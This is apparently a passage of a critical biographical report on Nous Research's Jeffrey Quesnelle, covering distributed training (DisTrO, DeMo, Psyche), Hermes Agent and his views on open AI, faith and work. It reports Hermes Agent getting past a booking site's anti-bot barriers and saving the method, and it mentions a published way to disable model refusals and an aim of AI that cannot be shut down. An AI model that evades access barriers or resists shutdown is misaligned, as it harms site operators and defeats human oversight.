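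For the report, the team pre-trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with Llama 2's architecture on 105 billion tokens, once with AdamW and once with DisTrO. The DisTrO model finished with a loss, or average prediction error, of 2.373, compared with 2.449 for AdamW. Each GPU received 86.8 MB per step with DisTrO and 74.4 GB with AdamW, which the team reported as an 857-fold reduction. The DisTrO run took 19.8 hours, compared with 17.1 for AdamW.

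The size of that reduction depends on how the data is counted. Each machine's own contribution shrank 857-fold, from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB. But the 74.4 GB figure assumes that a GPU receives a full gradient from each of the other 31. Data-centre software normally adds gradients together on the way, so each GPU receives less than 5 GB. Compared with that, DisTrO cut incoming data only about 50-fold, to 86.8 MB, which the report estimates would take 6.94 seconds to download at 100 megabits per second. Over 25,000 steps this comes to 48 hours, so the run would have taken more than three times as long on home connections, unless the machines could compute and download at the same time.

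The DeMo paper reports a fuller test with models of about 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens using 64 H100s, with different values of k. The table shows how much data each GPU sent per step and the models' accuracy on HellaSwag, the sentence-ending test also used for YaRN.

| Method | 300M: data sent | 300M: HellaSwag | 1B: data sent | 1B: HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
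| AdamW | 636.9 MB | 35% | 2,416.6 MB | 43% |
| DeMo, k = 32 | 29.9 MB | 37% | 110.3 MB | 48% |
| DeMo, k = 8 | 7.5 MB | 38% | 27.6 MB | 47% |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 1.9 MB | 36% | 6.9 MB | 44% |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 0.9 MB | 35% | 3.4 MB | 41% |

In these runs, k = 2 was enough to reach a lower training loss than AdamW, but AdamW used recommended learning rates because searching for the best ones over such long runs would have taken too much compute. In a shorter experiment that did include this search, with the 300M model and about 6 billion tokens, DeMo did worse than AdamW after the same number of steps. This is the fairer comparison, and it makes the paper's conclusion that DeMo causes "no noticeable slowdown in convergence" look too strong. It also suggests that DisTrO's lower loss in August may have been partly due to comparing it with an untuned AdamW. DeMo still did better than DiLoCo, an earlier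 method in which machines train alone for many steps between exchanges.

Downloads are a bigger difficulty for a volunteer network. They grow with the number of machines, because each machine has to fetch every other machine's components. With k = 8 and the 1B model, a machine in a group of about 90 would download as much data as one full gradient. Peng and colleagues write that they designed DeMo mainly for a small number of data centres, each of which can use ordinary training internally. Every participant must also be able to hold the whole model. Quesnelle concedes in the interview that for the largest models this takes more than one of Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, so fast links are still useful.

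### From the 15B run to Psyche

In the first public trial, in December 2024, Nous pre-trained a 15-billion-parameter model on H100s at several sites in the United States and Europe, and streamed its progress on a website. According to VentureBeat, the hardware came from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data Group, Crusoe Cloud and the Andromeda Cluster. The run showed that the method worked between distant data centres run by professional operators, but did not test it on hobbyists' spare graphics cards.

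Nous needed a way to organise strangers so they could take part. Quesnelle says that he and his colleagues wanted no central server or middleman, and that cryptocurrency had already solved the problem of getting computers to agree when their owners don't trust each other. The result was Psyche, which Nous Research lists as released on 14 May 2025. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that the 15B run had already used Psyche's code.

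Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the design. A program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, keeps the list of participants and supplies the random numbers used to assign training text and to choose who checks that the others are taking part. The GPUs send their updates directly to one another. Training runs in blocks of, for example, 500 steps, and between blocks newcomers can download the current model and others can leave.

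Psyche also changes DeMo in two ways. Machines start the next step while the previous step's updates are still arriving, which hides much of the delay but means they work from a slightly outdated model. They also send only each component's position and sign (plus or minus). Nous found that the components' sizes added practically nothing, and leaving them out made the messages more than three times smaller.

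Cheating is harder to deal with. A participant might send false updates to save effort or sabotage the model. Nous could give two machines the same text and compare their results, but these differ slightly even when nobody cheats, because chips round numbers differently and DeMo leaves each machine with its own momentum. Nous therefore planned to accept results within a normal range. That range has to be wide enough to accept valid work but narrow enough to stop an attacker from pushing the model a little at every step. Malhotra told Schwartz that the crypto layer would discourage bad actors. But at Psyche's launch, Nous still called practical verification "an open problem" and started with a restricted test network.

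### Consilience and the question of scale

Psyche's first run was to train Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, on 20 trillion tokens. Nous chose the size so that one server could train the model and one Nvidia 3090, a consumer graphics card, could run it. The company used broad web text and code, with no final training stage aimed at benchmark scores, because it wanted a model representative of human writing.

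The plan appears to have stopped early. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, PsycheFoundation last updated a 40B checkpoint on 14 August 2025, three months after the launch, and then turned to 4B models. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever but doesn't give the number of tokens processed. It announces a move "from provability to performance". The small models would test mixtures of training data for a future foundation model, and Psyche would also fine-tune Hermes 4 on ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B.

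Even the full plan was small compared with training runs at leading laboratories. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so Consilience would have needed about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, took nearly eight times as many. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts xAI's Colossus data centre at 350 megawatts, with plans for 1.5 gigawatts. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and runs at 40% of its top speed, a 350-megawatt site could complete the full Consilience run in about half a day.

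Better compression does not close this gap by itself, because large companies can use it too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one giant company across its own sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how such a company could split a 10-gigawatt run into ten one-gigawatt blocks. Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they resort to this. Quesnelle says the easiest use of DeMo is to connect two data centres with the same owner.

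Nous responds that much hardware sits idle and that owners lose little by lending it to Psyche, since they can withdraw at short notice when something pays better. The company also argues that the updates grow more slowly than the model, so communication should hinder training less as models get larger. The second argument is plausible but concerns the network, whereas the shortage Quesnelle described in 2024 was of chips. Nous does not appear to have followed Consilience with a larger pre-training run by December 2026, although little information is public about Psyche after 2025. The $90 million it raised that October is for a business version of Hermes Agent, its separate agent software.

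## His role and public views in 2026

### From chief executive to chief technology officer

Quesnelle, formerly chief executive of Nous, is now its chief technology officer. Wikipedia's *Nous Research* listed him as CEO in mid-2025, and the notes to Real Vision's *URGENT* (2026), an episode of Raoul Pal's podcast dated 8 January, also give him that title. By late May, Detroit Catholic's *Archdiocese of Detroit to host AI conference* (2026) called him chief technology officer, the title he used on his personal site in August. In October Dina named Dillon Rolnick as chief executive. Rolnick had already spoken for the company on 4 March, in TBPN Digest's *Nous Research launches Hermes agent and hackathon* (2026).

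The change therefore probably came between January and May 2026. The exact date is uncertain, partly because podcast notes often repeat an old biography.

The details of his duties are also unclear. In an undated interview on the podcast Practical AI, from after mid-March 2026, he said that expanding Nous's products for businesses took up a lot of his time. In 2025 he described Bowen Peng as the company's chief scientist, but how the two divide the technical work is not public.

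### Hermes Agent

Nous's main product is now Hermes Agent, an open-source program that carries out tasks for its user. It is separate from the company's Hermes models, and users choose which model it runs.

A language model can only produce text, so it needs a second program, called a harness, to act on anything. The harness sends the model the user's request along with a list of available actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. If the model's reply includes a request for one of these actions, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the job is finished.

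Quesnelle compares the model to a brain and the harness to a body. He argues that a weaker model in a better harness can beat a stronger model in a worse one, just as an average person with an athlete's body may get more done than someone with a very high IQ who can't move. He calls the analogy imperfect and offers no test results to support the claim.

Nous first built the agent for its own researchers. Quesnelle says that top AI researchers are now paid like NFL quarterbacks, which favours the richest companies, so Nous tried to automate some of their work. His co-founder Teknium developed the tool, though Quesnelle says Teknium barely knew how to code and could not have written such a program without AI. Product Hunt's *Nous Research* dates the public launch to 26 February 2026 and a desktop version to 3 June. The code is free under the MIT licence. TBPN Digest describes the agent as aimed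 at people unwilling to pay more than a few dollars a day for Claude.

Quesnelle wanted an agent that improved with use. The developers built in only a few basic abilities, such as running code and browsing the web, and wrote instructions encouraging the model to note anything that might be useful again. Some of these notes become "skills", or procedures for particular tasks, and others record how the user likes to be treated. The agent can also look through past conversations.

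He gives the example of asking the agent to book a restaurant while he was flying to a company meeting. Booking sites try to block automated visitors, and the agent worked for 30 to 45 minutes before it found the interface behind the site and could offer him a table. It then saved a skill for booking restaurants in Las Vegas. When he asked for another table the next day, it didn't have to work out the method again.

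Quesnelle describes this as a success, but the agent had also found a way past barriers meant to block programs like it, and had saved the method to use again. An agent that learns from experience can learn to do things that other people would object to.

What the agent learns is stored in the notes, not the model's weights, so users can switch to a newer model and keep the skills or share them with colleagues. At Nous, engineers gave one agent read-only access to the company's servers and databases and used it to trace website errors. After about a month, it had collected enough skills for support staff to ask it about a customer's account without involving an engineer. Nous hopes to sell this kind of use to other companies. Dina says its planned business version will let them choose models by price and goal and keep ownership of what they know.

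Hermes Agent also changed how Quesnelle works. In March 2025 he hardly used AI for coding because the problems that stumped him were too subtle for it, although he expected that to change within two or three years. A little more than a year later, he said on Practical AI that he had believed he was a better coder than any AI until about six months earlier, but had since had to admit that he no longer was. He now says Hermes Agent wrote 99.99% of its own code.

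He still complains that AI solves problems in ugly ways because it has no human taste. A later project at Nous Research supports his complaint. The *Nous Blog* describes how 1,393 copies of the agent, working for about 19 hours, reorganised its code and removed 34.4% of the Python outside the tests, so the earlier code had evidently been much longer than necessary. The models cost about $19,300, while Nous estimated that people would have charged between $150,000 and $1.8 million, or about 8 to 93 times as much.

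By October 2026, Nous Research counted more than 24 million clones (copies of the code) of Hermes Agent. One person or automated system can make many clones, so this is not the number of users. The company also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of all tokens AI models process worldwide, but that figure is especially uncertain because no company can see everyone else's traffic. Nous calls Hermes Agent the world's most widely used open-source harness.

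### Nvidia and the supply of open models

An open-source harness doesn't remove the need for open-weight models. In 2024 Quesnelle had feared that Meta would retreat from releasing them. On Practical AI he says the company spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Llama 4, got "essentially a paperweight" and began to ask what it gained from giving models away. Meanwhile, he says, Chinese companies had discovered that a free model could make them famous.

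Nous has itself fine-tuned a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, to reinforce what it calls Western values, and measured the effect with 803 prompts. This departs from the idea behind the early Hermes models, which were supposed to follow each user's views.

Quesnelle now places more hope in Nvidia. The company has a clear reason to pay for open models, because whichever model people choose will probably run on its chips. In his words, "the house always wins". On 16 March, NVIDIA (2026) announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that will share research, data and computing power to train an open model on Nvidia's cloud. The first model will be the basis for the Nemotron 4 series. Nous was not among the eight founding members, but a 4 June announcement by Prime Intellect (2026) lists it as a member.

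This makes the supply of open models more secure only while it suits Nvidia. The company could change its mind, as Meta did. The coalition also trains on Nvidia's own cloud rather than on a network that volunteers control. Nvidia has invested in Nous, which gives Nous another reason to speak well of it.

### The case for spreading AI widely

On Pal's podcast in January, Quesnelle argued that nobody can stop the AI race and that nation-states should not control the technology through a few chosen companies. He had explained his reasons more fully at the end of *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*.

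AI models run on matrix multiplication, which is ordinary arithmetic on tables of numbers. Quesnelle argues that now that people know such arithmetic can produce intelligence, others can repeat the result, and no government can ban multiplication. He also thinks that whoever first builds a self-improving AI may gain the kind of advantage the United States had when it alone had atomic weapons.

If powerful AI is coming anyway, Quesnelle sees two options. Either a small group keeps it and everyone else has to hope that group is on their side, or everyone has it. He prefers the second, which he compares to America's approach to firearms, where people are armed and know that others are too. He distrusts AI leaders who call the technology dangerous and conclude that they should be the ones to build it, and he names Anthropic's chief executive as an example. He adds that even if such a person is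 good, someone else may take over the company.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues in an interview with Carnegie Council that AI is not inevitable, because people decide what to build and who benefits from it. Quesnelle is right that nobody can make the world forget how language models work, but this doesn't mean that nobody can slow the building of stronger ones. He says governments could control atomic bombs because bombs need physical materials, but the largest models also need physical goods, namely tens of thousands of advanced chips. A shortage of those chips led Nous to develop DisTrO.

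Open release also limits what a developer can do about misuse. A company that finds criminals using a model on its own servers can change the model or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The developer can't rely on the model to keep refusing dangerous requests either, because users can alter it. Nous has published a method for finding and disabling the neurons involved in a model's refusals.

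Training over the internet could weaken oversight further. Inspectors can visit a single data centre, but they would struggle to find and stop a training run spread over many machines in different countries. Quesnelle wants an AI that "exists nowhere and therefore can't be shut down", and says that Nous studied distributed training partly because governments might try to outlaw open-source AI. The danger from distributed training is still mostly in the future, since Psyche's known runs were comparatively small. But the weights of every open-weight model are already hard to recall once released.

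When his interviewer asked how uncensored, decentralised models could be safe, Quesnelle proposed making people legally responsible for whatever their AI does, as an owner is if a dog bites somebody. This would give people a strong reason to build careful systems. He accepts that some would still create rogue AIs, and that the authorities would have to hunt them down.

Liability could work well for a business whose agent loses a customer's money. It is much weaker against someone who hides, or who causes more harm than any court could remedy. It also requires an identifiable owner, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that exists nowhere. Quesnelle's proposal covers misuse of a model after its release, but not what anyone could do if the release itself was a mistake.

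He is less sure about superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at everything. He concedes that such a system could foresee and prevent an attempt to unplug it, and that he hasn't decided what to think about this. As a devout Catholic, he believes that everything will ultimately be all right, and he says he would worry more if he saw the world in purely material terms. This answer is candid but gives people who don't share his faith no reason to be reassured.

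### Work and human worth

In *The Church and Artificial Intelligence*, a Detroit Catholic podcast evidently from 2024, Quesnelle also argued that people should harness AI and need not fear it. He and the other guest, Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company runs the Catholic search tool Magisterium AI, discussed the guardrails society would need to avoid widespread disruption. They also suggested that the Church might soon need encyclicals, or papal teaching letters, on the effects of AI.

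The Vatican presented Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026. Quesnelle told Detroit Catholic that he was encouraged to see the pope challenge AI leaders to apply Catholic social teaching. The encyclical warns against misusing AI as a weapon of war, but he read it mainly as a framework, not a set of detailed policies. He says it reviews what popes since Leo XIII have taught about society and then applies their principles to AI. These principles include the dignity of every person and the idea that the world's goods are meant for everyone.

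On 11 June he spoke at a conference on AI and ministry at Sacred Heart Major Seminary in Detroit. According to Detroit Catholic's *Catholic thinkers, tech leaders tackle deep questions about AI and ministry*, he said that if someone's work can be empirically verified and quantified, AI models would likely outperform them at it within a year and a half (by around December 2027).

The condition about verification reflects how companies train recent models, which he had explained in the March 2025 interview. A model attempts a problem and scores one if its final answer is right and zero if wrong. Training then strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers, and a computer can repeat this millions of times. This works best in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but no such test exists for whether a story is moving. Quesnelle thinks that kind of taste comes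 from living a human life, which models have not done.

His forecast is hard to score because he gave no probability and many jobs combine tasks a computer can check with tasks it can't. A computer can check an accountant's sums, but how well the accountant calms a frightened client is harder to measure. AI could outperform people at most of the checkable tasks by the end of 2027 and still leave many of their jobs in place.

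He also told the conference that being outperformed does not make a person worth less. In his view, people have dignity because God made them in His image, and no machine can take that away. He quoted a passage in which the pope condemns the idea that people must earn their worth and that the more efficient are more valuable. If worth depended on output, a machine that produced more than a person would make that person less valuable.

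This depends on what "in His image" means. In 2025 he said that Western readers had usually taken it to mean intelligence, which separates people from animals. On that reading, an intelligent machine would be a threat. He prefers a reading he describes as older, in which people resemble God because they can have a relationship with Him. His view of human worth therefore doesn't require AI to be unintelligent, which helps his argument because he has described AI's abilities in different ways. In 2025 he credited the newest models with real logical reasoning, but at the seminary he spoke of AI as borrowing the rationality God had put into the universe.

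With this argument, Quesnelle explains why someone who loses a job to AI still matters, but not how that person will earn a living. He expects serious disruption and compares the next ten years to the Industrial Revolution, which he says put huge numbers of people out of work and helped bring about two world wars. He leaves open where society will find a place for people whose work AI takes over.

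He also worries about how AI will affect its users. On Practical AI, he wondered whether children who grow up with it will learn to think critically if the answer to every question has always been that "the computer knows". He says AI should make people better than they were the day before, and that this requires responsible use. Yet to get the most out of Hermes Agent, he advises users to describe the result they want and let the agent work out how to achieve it. That saves time but removes the problem-solving practice he values in his own education as a programmer.
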